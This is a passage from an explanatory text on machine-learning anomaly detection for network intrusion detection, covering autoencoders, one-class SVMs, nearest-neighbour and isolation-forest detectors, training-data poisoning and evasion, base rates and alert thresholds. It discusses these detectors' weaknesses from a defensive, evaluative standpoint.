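The last autoencoder can detect unusual combinations of errors that a simple total would miss. If two groups normally have high errors at the same time, a high error in only one of them is suspicious, even if it isn't especially large. Kitsune is "online" in the sense that it learns from a stream in a single pass, but it stops adapting once it starts scoring.

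Small networks are also faster, because the computation in a layer grows with the number of inputs multiplied by the number of outputs. On a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, splitting the features among 35 autoencoders raised the speed from about 1,000 packets a second to 5,400.

Kitsune is also less exposed to the problem in the diagonal example, because it rescales features to the training range and its sigmoid outputs can't go above 1. A rescaled value of 20, like that of the 1-gigabyte theft in the earlier example, therefore gives an error of at least 19 on that feature. Kitsune can still miss unusual combinations of values inside the normal range if the network rebuilds them well.

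Mirsky and colleagues tested nine attacks, eight on a network of surveillance cameras and one, a Mirai malware infection, on a network of household devices. Every method trained on the first million packets. Kitsune beat two other online methods overall. The researchers also compared it with a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical method that could go through the training data many times. Kitsune did better on six of the nine attacks when each threshold was set so that misses and false alarms were equally common.

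These are good results for such light hardware, but the test conditions were favourable. Cameras produce very regular traffic, and a million packets covered only 8 to 52 minutes, so the tests didn't include a change from day to night, a new device or a software update. The researchers also used the labelled test traffic to pick thresholds, including one that falsely flagged 0.1% of benign packets, which would mean about one false alarm a second at around 1,000 packets a second.

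### Attacks hidden in the training data

Kitsune treats everything it receives during training as benign, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that an attacker who is already on the network may escape detection. The diagonal example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data contains 98 normal flows, half at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), and two attack flows at (10, −10) and (−10, 10). Squared error gives extreme points a lot of weight. The normal flows' squared distances from the origin add up to 196, and the attacks' add up to 400. A linear autoencoder with one number in its bottleneck will therefore keep the attacks' direction. It rebuilds the attacks perfectly and turns every normal flow into (0, 0), with an error of 1, so contaminating 2% of the training data is enough to make the detector score normal flows as more anomalous than attacks.

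Real autoencoders have larger bottlenecks, so they can often learn to reconstruct both the attacks and the normal traffic. The damage is then harder to notice, because normal traffic still has a low error and nothing seems wrong until a similar attack goes unreported.

Ozbek and colleagues measured the effect on readings from a water-treatment testbed. They trained 11 detectors on normal data, then added attack readings equal to between 1% and 10% of the training set, chosen either at random or for being closest to the average normal reading. Methods based on distances to neighbouring points were affected most. The two autoencoders ranked in the middle, and principal component analysis was among the most stable, so the reversal above is not inevitable. They rescaled all the training values to between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of a few extreme readings. Adding modest noise to normal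 readings did little harm to any method.

Good results on clean data did not predict which detectors would perform well on contaminated data. The test was somewhat lenient, because Ozbek and colleagues set the thresholds with correctly labelled data. A company that doesn't know its records contain attacks would probably set its thresholds with those records.

One response is to leave suspicious data out of training. Mirsky and colleagues suggest scoring each packet first and learning only from those with low scores, though this assumes that the detector has already learned enough to score packets sensibly. They also recommend running a signature-based detector alongside. Kamiguchi and Nishio's own method leaves out network gateways that seem infected. They also describe an alternative, an autoencoder that learns to rebuild only normal examples but needs a second anomaly detector during training.

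*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes cleaning the data before training, so that any ordinary detector can use it, and claims to produce a "guaranteed high-integrity, clean dataset". That guarantee is hard to believe in general. Without labels, a cleaning method has to identify which rows look abnormal, which is the same problem the detector faces. It may keep attacks that resemble normal traffic and remove rare but harmless activity, which the detector will then flag.

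### Traffic shaped to keep the error low

Attackers can also adjust their traffic after an autoencoder has been trained, so that it reconstructs the traffic well and the attack passes as benign. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) tested two ways to detect such attempts. Both examine packet timing, because the evasion method in the study changes only that.

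The first check compares the error in the timing features with the total error. A manipulated flow may have a low total error, but an unusually large share of it comes from timing. In a test on 78,116 windows of traffic from household devices, half of them manipulated, this check missed 111 manipulated windows and raised two false alarms. For one smart light bulb, however, it caught only 28% of manipulated port scans and 24% of manipulated attempts to identify the services running on a device.

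The second check is a small, separate autoencoder trained only on normal packet timing. It caught 98.6% of 1,342 manipulated windows and raised one false alarm.

These numbers overstate the threat from the manipulated traffic. Real packets need timestamps that a computer can record and that always move forward. When the researchers saved the manipulated traffic as real packets, the reconstruction errors returned almost to their original levels. The first check used versions that existed only in memory, while the second used the saved packets, many of which the original detector would probably have caught anyway.

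Bunzel and Siwakoti used one dataset and one family of evasion methods, and they assumed the attacker did not know about the extra checks. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the checks could try to defeat those too, or could change other features instead of timing.

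## Boundaries, distances and isolation trees

An autoencoder scores a flow by how well it can rebuild that flow. Other one-class detectors score a flow by its position relative to the normal data. Some draw a boundary around the normal flows, some measure the distance to nearby normal flows, and some count how many random cuts it takes to separate a flow from the rest.

An example small enough to calculate by hand shows where they differ. As in the diagonal example, the two features are packets sent and packets received, both rescaled, and they match in normal traffic. The ten training flows now form two clusters, web browsing at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and backups at (16, 16), (17, 17), (18, 18), (19, 19) and (20, 20). Three new flows arrive:

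- "inside", at (1.5, 1.5), in the middle of the web browsing
- "between", at (10, 10), in the empty space halfway between the clusters
- "far", at (40, 40), twice as large as anything in the training data

All three lie on the diagonal, so the linear autoencoder from the earlier example rebuilds them perfectly and flags none of them.

### Spheres and kernels

Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest sphere that holds most of the normal data. Chang, Lee and Lin write the problem as

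minimise R² + C × (sum of all ξ_i), subject to ‖φ(x_i) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Here *a* is the centre of the sphere, R is its radius, and ξ_i allows training flow *i* to lie outside the sphere, with a penalty weighted by C. The function φ can first map the data into another space. A new flow is an outlier if its squared distance from the centre is more than R².

Without φ, and with C high enough to keep every training flow inside, the sphere in the example has its centre at (10, 10) and a radius of 14.1. The far flow is 42.4 from the centre, so the detector flags it. But the between flow is exactly at the centre, so it scores as more normal than any real web connection. A single sphere will miss any attack that falls between two kinds of normal activity.

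A kernel gives the boundary a more flexible shape. It is a function that computes the dot product of two flows after φ has moved them, so the software never has to calculate φ itself. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which fades with distance like the bumps in a radial basis function network:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / c)

The constant *c* is the kernel's width.

*Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 2000) describes the one-class support vector machine, which uses a flat boundary in the kernel's space instead of a sphere. The boundary separates the training data from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. With a Gaussian kernel, a separating boundary always exists. Every mapped flow has length 1, because k(x, x) = 1, and every pair has a positive dot product, so all the flows lie on the same side of the origin. Schölkopf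 and colleagues also note that the sphere and the flat boundary give equivalent results for this kernel.

The optimisation problem is

minimise ½‖w‖² + (sum of all ξ_i) / (νn) − ρ, subject to w · φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

where *w* sets the direction of the boundary, ρ sets its offset and *n* is the number of training flows. The solution is a weighted sum of kernels centred on some of the training flows, called support vectors, and the detector flags a new flow if the sum is below ρ.

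The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, is an upper bound on the share of training flows left outside the boundary. With 10,000 benign flows and ν = 0.01, at most 100 of them can fall outside. ν is also a lower bound on the share of flows that become support vectors. In one of the paper's toy problems, ν = 0.1 left 3% of the points outside and made 24% of them support vectors.

This is a convenient way to set the false positive rate, but only for the training data. If normal traffic changes next month, its false positive rate can exceed ν. A very low ν is also risky when the training data contain attacks, because the boundary then has to include them.

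The width *c* matters at least as much. As ν approaches 1, the method gives all ten training flows equal weight, so new flows can be compared by their average kernel value with the training flows. With *c* = 8, the average is 0.32 for the inside flow and practically zero for the between and far flows, so the detector can flag both. With *c* = 800, the averages are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.16, and the between flow again looks more normal than the inside flow. A narrow kernel avoids this, but the detector then also flags benign flows that fall only slightly outside the training data. The right width is hard to choose without examples of future attacks.

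### Deep SVDD and collapse

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that normal flows land close to a chosen centre, and the anomaly score is the squared distance from it:

score(x) = ‖network(x) − centre‖²

In principle the network can learn which differences matter, but it can also reduce the training error to zero by mapping every input, normal or abnormal, to the centre, which gives every attack a score of zero. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reports that Deep SVDD does this when it trains for too long.

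Developers can make this harder by removing the constants that a network adds at each layer and choosing a centre other than zero. A network whose weights are all zero then returns zero, which no longer matches the centre.

A partial collapse would be harder to notice. Suppose the network returns the centre plus the difference between packets sent and packets received. Every training flow in the example lands on the centre, and a one-sided flow such as (2, 18) gets a high score, so the detector seems to work. But the between and far flows also score zero, because the network has discarded the overall amount of traffic. The linear autoencoder has the same blind spot, and training on normal data gives no sign of it.

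### Nearest neighbours and local outlier factor

A nearest-neighbour detector has almost nothing to train. It stores the normal flows and scores a new one by its average distance to the *k* closest of them:

score(x) = (sum of distances from x to its k nearest training flows) / k

Here, distance is the sum of the differences in each feature, and *k* = 2. The inside flow scores 1. The between flow is 12 away from both (4, 4) and (16, 16), so it scores 12, and the far flow scores 41. No training flow scores more than 3 against the others, so any threshold from 3 up to 12 catches both outlying flows without a false alarm.

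The method misses any attack that lies close to a few normal flows, and two copies of an attack in the training data would be enough to give that attack a score of zero here. It is also slow on busy networks, because it has to compare each new flow with stored ones. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2021) survey detector families in *Unsupervised Algorithms to Detect Zero-Day Attacks* and identify neighbour-based methods as the only family whose scoring time isn't constant.

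A less obvious problem arises when some normal activity is much more varied than the rest. If the backups were at (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80), (90, 90) and (100, 100), ten times as spread out as before, an attack at (8, 8) would score only 9, even though it is well outside the tight web cluster. Ordinary backups would score between 20 and 30, so any threshold that caught the attack would also flag every backup.

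*LOF*, by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, introduces the local outlier factor for this situation. Its example has 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a dense one, and a stray point just outside the dense cluster. The paper shows that no single distance rule of the usual kind can flag the stray point without also flagging points in the loose cluster.

The local outlier factor compares how crowded a flow's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. It takes three steps:

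1. The reachability distance from flow *p* to a neighbour *o* is the actual distance between them, or the distance from *o* to its own *k*th nearest neighbour if that is larger. This smooths out small random differences inside a cluster.
2. The local density of *p* is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its *k* nearest neighbours.
3. The local outlier factor of *p* is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of *p*.

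Deep inside an even cluster, the factor is about 1. For the attack at (8, 8), the reachability distances are 8 and 10, so its density is 1/9. Both its neighbours have a density of 1/3, so its factor is 3. No training flow in either cluster has a factor above 1.25, so the attack now stands out. In the original example, the inside, between and far flows have factors of 0.83, 4 and 13.7.

Repeated rows can break the calculation, because a flow with at least *k* exact duplicates can have reachability distances that are all zero, which makes its density infinite. Breunig and colleagues assume there are no duplicates, and suggest counting only neighbours at different positions when there are. Network data need this correction because a device that checks in with its server every minute can produce hundreds of identical rows. Without the correction, a check-in that took one millisecond longer than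 the others could have an infinite outlier factor.

### Isolation forests

Isolation forests, introduced by Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), rely on anomalies being easy to separate from the rest of the data. To grow a tree, the software picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and repeats this on each side until every flow is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Anomalies need few cuts to isolate. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) illustrates this with an outlying point isolated after three cuts and a central point that is still grouped with others at the depth limit. Some papers wrongly state the opposite, including one by Wilkie and colleagues, which says that anomalies require many branches.

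The forest averages the number of cuts over many trees and converts it into a score:

score(x) = 2^(−average number of cuts / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

H(n − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1), and *n* is the number of flows used to grow each tree. The value c(n) is a typical number of cuts and is unrelated to the kernel width. A flow's score is 0.5 if it needs exactly c(n) cuts and close to 1 if it needs very few.

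Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derive the exact average for data with one feature. If the training values in order are x_1 to x_n, the expected number of cuts for x_i is

sum for j = 2 to i of (x_j − x_(j−1)) / (x_i − x_(j−1)) + sum for j = i + 1 to n of (x_j − x_(j−1)) / (x_j − x_i)

The formula also works for the two-cluster example, because a cut in either feature divides flows on the diagonal in the same way. For a new flow between two training flows, the expected number of cuts is a linear interpolation between theirs. With trees grown on all ten flows and no depth limit, the inside flow needs 3.98 cuts on average, the between flow 3.36 and the far flow 3.05. With c(10) = 3.86, the scores are 0.49, 0.55 and 0.58.

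The scores are in a sensible order, but they are not much use. An isolation forest, like a random forest, makes no cuts beyond the largest training value, so the far flow gets the same score as (20, 20), an ordinary backup. The between flow gets the same score as (4, 4) and (16, 16). A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag four of the ten normal flows.

The result changes if the anomaly is in the training data. Adding the far flow to the ten normal ones stretches the range of possible cuts, and the forest then isolates it in 1.6 cuts on average. Adding the between flow instead lowers its average only to 3.0. Zheng and colleagues similarly conclude that isolation forests are less sensitive than nearest-neighbour methods to anomalies in the middle of the data, but also less dependent on a well-chosen parameter.

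Liu and colleagues report that the isolation forest also works well when the training data contain no anomalies. An example with ten flows is too small to refute this. In a large dataset, very few benign flows are as extreme as the outermost one, so a threshold that catches attacks far from normal traffic may cause few false alarms. But the method still can't distinguish an enormous malicious transfer from the largest legitimate one.

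Cutting along one feature at a time causes another error. Hariri and colleagues trained a forest on two clusters, one around (0, 10) and the other around (10, 0), and found what they call "ghost" clusters near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where anomaly scores were low although there was hardly any data. Each ghost cluster lines up with one real cluster horizontally and the other vertically, so many of the cuts that divide the real clusters also pass through it.

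In this example, the flow (2, 18) is in such a place. It sends as many packets as a web connection and receives as many as a backup, a combination that never occurs in training. The forest needs 3.57 cuts to isolate it, for a score of 0.53, so it looks more normal than the flows at the edges of the real clusters. The linear autoencoder detects it easily, with an error of 64. To remedy the forest's problem, Hariri and colleagues cut at random angles, which they found took about the same computing time.

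### Why the detectors disagree

Here are the scores together, with the highest score of any training flow for comparison. For the Gaussian kernel, the score is 1 minus the average kernel value, so that a higher score always means a more anomalous flow.

| Detector | Inside (1.5, 1.5) | Between (10, 10) | Far (40, 40) | Highest training flow |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Sphere without a kernel (distance from centre) | 12.0 | 0 | 42.4 | 14.1 |
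| Gaussian kernel, width 8 | 0.68 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian kernel, width 800 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 1 | 12 | 41 | 3 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.83 | 4 | 13.7 | 1.25 |
| Isolation forest | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The detectors disagree mainly on the between flow, which is close to the average of the normal data but not close to any normal flow. Each detector's result depends more on one of these facts than the other. The nearest-neighbour methods look best here, partly because the example has two clean features and no noise.

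Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, summarises a comparison on 11,888 benchmarks built from 19 general-purpose datasets by treating some classes as anomalies. Nearest neighbours and isolation forests did best, and the one-class support vector machine and SVDD did worst. Rankings vary more on attack data. According to Zoppi and colleagues, one comparison on the 1999 contest data favoured clustering over neighbour-based methods and the one-class support vector machine. Another found neighbour-based methods promising for single unusual records, and the one-class support vector machine better for records that are unusual only in context.

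### Choosing and scaling features

With all these methods, the developer decides what "far from normal" means before knowing which attacks will come, for example by choosing a kernel width, a distance measure or a list of features to cut. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that the sense in which their region is small depends on the kernel. Wilkie and colleagues note that a choice of distance often fails to carry over to zero-day attacks.

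Distances depend on the units of each feature, which are easy to get wrong. Suppose the features are bytes sent and failed logins. Benign flows differ by thousands of bytes, so a connection with 50 failed logins and an ordinary size looks closer to normal than a harmless download that is 500 bytes larger than any in training. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the benign data puts the two on a similar scale. An isolation forest doesn't need this step, because its cuts rescale with the data when the units change. Taking logarithms does affect it, because that changes the relative sizes of the gaps between values.

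A feature that never varies in the benign training data cannot be standardized, because its standard deviation is zero. This happens to the failed-login count if no benign connection had a failed login. If the column is dropped, 50 failed logins would not change the anomaly score. An isolation forest effectively ignores the column even if it is kept, because it only splits on features that vary. It would be safer to scale such a column by hand, or to add a simple rule that raises an alarm when its value changes.

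Too many features also cause trouble. Dietterich points out that a feature that appears twice counts twice in the distance, and that strongly correlated features have a similar effect. Flow records contain many correlated features, such as packets sent and bytes sent. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for correlation, but irrelevant features remain a problem. If 100 unrelated features each vary evenly between 0 and 1, two benign flows differ by about 33 in total, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so an attack that shifts one other feature by 1 is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

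Dietterich advises reducing the number of dimensions as far as possible. This is risky for unseen attacks, because a discarded column might have revealed the next one. Choosing columns by how well they separate known attacks would bring back the classifier's weakness. It is better to choose columns that record what an intruder can't easily avoid doing. Someone who steals a database has to move it off the network, whichever flaw they used to get in, so a count of outgoing bytes is worth keeping even if it never helped to detect an earlier attack.

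## From unusual activity to a useful alarm

An anomaly detector scores how unusual a flow is, but a security team wants to know whether somebody is attacking. The usual reason for treating the score as evidence of an attack goes back to Dorothy Denning, who assumed in a 1987 article that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally. Someone guessing passwords causes far more failed logins than a forgetful employee. Someone using a stolen account may log in at odd hours and run programs the owner never runs.

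Denning's premise is that malicious activity has features that normal use lacks. There are exceptions, such as zero-day attacks that behave like ordinary use. Even without exceptions, alarms would be useful only if unusual activity were malicious often enough to be worth checking. An employee working through the night before a deadline is unusual, and so is a misconfigured printer or the first day of a new video-call program. On most networks, such events are far more common than attacks.

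The premise is that P(unusual | malicious) is high, and a detector's detection rate measures how far this holds. The converse is that P(malicious | unusual) is high, which precision measures. A detector can have a detection rate of 100% and a precision close to zero.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but hardly anyone was running them on real networks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*, which researchers still treat as the standard criticism of the field.

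"Outside the Closed World" starts from the observation that machine learning is good at finding things similar to its training examples. An online shop recommends books by matching a customer with similar customers, and a spam filter trains on both spam and wanted mail. A detector trained only on normal traffic must instead pick out whatever differs from its examples. This works only if the examples cover all normal activity, which is the "closed world" of the title, and in real networks they do not.

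Sommer and Paxson concluded that anomaly detection, which researchers usually promote for finding new attacks, may be better suited to finding variants of known ones. A system that has examples of both known attacks and normal traffic can learn the boundary between them and make more reliable decisions.

This is a good argument about reliability, but a system trained that way is in effect a classifier and has the same trouble with unseen classes. The argument also doesn't mean that a one-class detector can't notice new attacks. Hindy and colleagues' autoencoder caught big floods without training on any attack, though its false alarms are a harder problem to solve.

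Errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson argued that intrusion detection therefore needs much lower error rates than the fields where machine learning had succeeded.

Even a correct alarm may not help much. A high score shows that a flow is unusual, but not what happened or whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Closing it requires knowledge of local policy. File sharing, for example, might be forbidden at a bank but routine at a university, and the traffic doesn't show which rule applies.

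Their remaining objection to the detectors themselves was that normal traffic varies enormously. The volume of data, length of connections and mix of applications can all change greatly within hours or even seconds. Averages over longer periods are steadier, but a short attack may not show up in them.

### Explanations and narrower targets

One reply to the semantic gap is to report which relationship between features a flow has broken. *XION* (2026) predicts each feature from related ones, using models fitted to benign traffic, and computes

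violation score = |actual value − predicted value| / typical prediction error on benign traffic

Suppose connections that send 14 packets usually send about 2,100 bytes, with a typical error of 300. A connection that sends 9,600 bytes in 14 packets has a violation score of 25. The system raises an alarm when at least two features have scores above a threshold, so that one random fluctuation isn't enough. (One oddity can still count twice, because a model that predicts packets from bytes may fail on the same connection.)

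An explanation such as "too many bytes for this number of packets" is more useful to an analyst than a score alone. But a new backup program might also send more bytes per packet than usual, so the analyst still has to find out what the connection was for.

Variable traffic is easier to handle if the detector monitors something narrow, as Sommer and Paxson recommended. *WADE* (2026) monitors applications written in WebAssembly, a format for compiled code that runs in browsers and on servers. A neural network predicts the next function that the application will call. If the application calls a function that never appeared in training, the prediction error is very large and the system raises an alarm at once. One program's behaviour varies far less than a company's traffic, so the converse of Denning's premise is more plausible here. However, such a detector won't notice an intruder who never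 touches that program.

### Base rates and precision

Bayes' rule shows how often an alarm is real. Let *m* be the share of events that are malicious:

precision = (m × detection rate) / (m × detection rate + (1 − m) × false positive rate)

If a network has 1,000,000 events a day and 20 are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of the malicious events finds 19. How useful its alarms are then depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. The two higher rates in this table come from tests, described in the next section, on attacks held out of training.

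| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|--|--|--|--|
| 18.5% | about 185,000 | 19 | 0.01% |
| 0.53% | about 5,300 | 19 | 0.36% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 19 | 66% |

Even a false positive rate of 0.53% leaves about 280 alarms to check for each real one. People tend to overlook this because they judge a test by its error rates and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

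In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to security. Axelsson considered a small installation with a couple of dozen users, producing 1,000,000 log records a day, and assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. This gives the 20 malicious events used above. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is about 66%. If the detection rate falls to 70%, precision only falls to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to around 2% even with perfect detection.

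Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Every anomaly detector in the comparison had a false positive rate at least ten times too high, while the best signature-based system in a US government evaluation came close to the target. At the rates of the weaker systems, between about one in ten and one in 1,000 alarms would have been real.

As Axelsson admits, these figures depend on a guess about how common intrusions are. They also count individual events, which makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a team needs only one alarm to discover an intrusion. If an intrusion leaves ten records and the detector catches each with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The team could therefore set a much stricter threshold and still find most intrusions. However, this fails if all ten records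 get nearly the same score, as seemed to happen with some attacks in Hindy and colleagues' test.

Precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use, because attacks make up a far larger share of benchmark data than of real traffic. The most accurate version of Pasdar and colleagues' military system had a precision of 97.7% and detected 67.9% of attacks, on data that was about half attacks. This gives a false positive rate of roughly 1.6%. On the network above, the same system would raise about 16,000 false alarms a day and 14 real ones, so only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real.

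### What reaches the analysts

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that reviews alerts from all their security tools. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at one such centre, which serves a US supercomputing centre. Its team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. This is the same precision as in the top row of the table, although these alerts came from hand-written rules, not anomaly detectors.

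Most of the other alerts were not errors in the ordinary sense. At least 27% concerned real attacks that failed. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched an event that turned out to have a legitimate explanation. If failed attacks count as real, precision is at least 27% instead of 0.01%, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing which alerts were counted as real attacks. Benign triggers also show why the converse fails, since a suspicious event can happen for a good reason.

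In November 2021 an attacker broke into a server through a badly configured database and used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The monitoring tool raised about 1,100 alerts, nearly all about what the server did after the attacker took control. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in those years. Lowering a threshold on network data wouldn't help detect attacks that leave no visible trace in it.

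Other estimates of alert volume are much lower. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at about 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000. It also cites reports of well over 10,000 and notes that no standard benchmark exists. Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting alerts at different stages, since automatic systems handle many of them before a person sees them. The supercomputing centre, for example, has blocked some addresses automatically since 2020.

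Having 5,300 false alarms a day would overwhelm most teams. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 440 hours, or 55 people working eight-hour shifts. In a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, two-thirds of teams could not keep up with their alerts, and nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated.

Too many false alarms can also make analysts worse at recognising real ones. Axelsson had to rely on studies of power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites a later security experiment, run by Dutt and colleagues in 2012. Some participants practised on a set of alarms that was 52% real, and others on a set that was only 12% real. When both groups then judged a set that was 32% real,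 those who had practised with more real threats found more of them and made fewer false accusations. If a detector flags 95% of attacks but analysts recognise only 60% of real alarms, they discover 57% of attacks.

According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts or skimming them by severity, which leaves blind spots that a skilled attacker can use. The survey covers 87 core studies of software that filters, ranks or groups alerts, but only a few of them tested the software in a working operations centre.

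Some of this software learns from analysts' past decisions and closes alerts like those they dismissed before. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that such systems reportedly reduce workload by a large amount and miss few threats, but that purely statistical ones can be brittle when a new pattern appears. The closed-set problem then returns at a later stage. An anomaly detector may correctly flag a new attack, but the triage software may then close the alert because it resembles many harmless ones.

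### Learned detectors in use

Recent evidence on deployment partly supports Sommer and Paxson. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that many studies report near-perfect scores, yet real intrusions often go unnoticed for weeks or months. It finds that careless random splits of the data inflate results, and that averages can hide severe failures on particular attacks.

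*Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) took a random forest that had done well on benchmark data and tested it on live traffic in a laboratory. There the forest raised almost no alarms, and Suricata, a signature-based detector, made most of the useful detections. The combined system raised its strictest alerts only when both detectors agreed, so with so few alarms from the forest, it was not shown to be better than Suricata alone. Unlike this classifier, a one-class detector on an unfamiliar network would more likely have failed by flagging nearly everything.

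Machine learning is no longer rare in operations centres. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The category is broad and includes tools that individual analysts use on their own, so these figures don't show how many teams rely on anomaly detection.

Hand-written rules involve a similar trade-off. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour create significantly more work than specific ones, though security teams believe they will catch more attacks. Any method that looks for more than exact matches to known attacks is likely to flag more harmless activity too.

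### Choosing a threshold

The most common way to set a threshold uses benign data that the model did not train on. The developer scores these flows and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of benign flows will trigger alarms, as long as future traffic resembles the sample. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on four classifiers and measured rates between 0.97% and 1.04% on separate benign flows. The method was accurate in this test, but the paper split one dataset at random and describes its results as ceilings, not estimates of performance in the field.

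A false-alarm rate of 1% still means 10,000 false alarms per million benign events, but much stricter thresholds are hard to estimate. At Axelsson's rate of 0.001%, only one in 100,000 benign flows should score above the threshold, so one odd flow in a sample of that size could move the threshold a long way. To have ten flows above it, the developer would need a million flows, all of them truly benign.

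Percentile thresholds can also mislead if the developer calculates them from the traffic under inspection. A 95th-percentile rule then flags 5% of flows whatever the traffic contains. Pasdar and colleagues' autoencoder flagged 18,735 of 374,695 samples under such a rule, within one sample of 5%. On a day without attacks, every alarm would be false. If attacks made up 40% of the traffic, the rule could catch at most an eighth of them. In *Diagnosing Unknown Attacks in Smart Homes Using Abductive Reasoning* (2024), percentile thresholds on an isolation forest did badly for most types of attack, and the 99th percentile excluded most of the anomalies.

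Pasdar and colleagues replaced the percentile with clustering. They rescale the reconstruction errors to between 0 and 1, then use the k-means algorithm to sort them into two groups, keeping each value as close as possible to its group's average. The lowest error in the higher group becomes the threshold, so the share of alarms can change with the traffic.

The method works well when the scores form two groups. Suppose six benign flows have errors of 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, and two attacks have errors of 20 and 22. K-means puts the attacks in a group of their own. Without the attacks, it still makes two groups, and the benign flows at 4 and 5 become the anomalous one. A very large error can also make k-means miss attacks. If a flood with an error of 1,000 arrives alongside the two attacks, k-means puts the flood in one group and everything else in the other, so the attacks at 20 and 22 count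 as normal. Rescaling the errors doesn't change any of these groupings.

Developers who have labelled attacks sometimes choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) uses the index for messages in electrical substations, on data that were about 93% normal. The index weights both rates equally, however rare attacks are. A threshold with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate therefore scores higher (0.90) than one with 80% and 0.1% (0.799). If 20 of a million events are attacks, the higher-scoring threshold catches three more of them but raises about 49,000 more false alarms.

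A team can instead start from the number of alarms it has time to check. If it can handle 100 a day, it reviews the 100 highest-scoring events and ignores the rest. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues recommend this approach in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) because fixed thresholds usually produce too many alarms or too few. In one company's network, a single security tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week.

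Their method gives each alert a risk score. An alert scores higher if the rule that triggered it is severe, if many alerts or many different kinds affect the same machine within a short time, if that kind of alert is rare, or if it doesn't recur at regular intervals. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a large outgoing transfer may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day could mean that malware is stealing data. Across eight datasets the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. Most of the data came from test networks, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that the top 100 alerts contain the attack.

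An alarm budget limits the work but not the number of missed attacks. An attacker could fill all 100 places with a noisy flood while stealing data. Grouping alerts by machine or incident makes this harder, since the flood would then take up only a few places.

Detectors can also wait for repeated evidence. WADE raises an alarm immediately if its prediction error is above the 99.99th percentile, but it also has lower thresholds, at the 99.95th and 99.9th percentiles, for errors that persist over consecutive steps. If errors were independent, three in a row above the 99.9th percentile would happen by chance about once in a billion steps. But real errors tend to come in runs, because an unusual but harmless task usually lasts more than one step, so false alarms would be more frequent than that.

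### When normal activity changes

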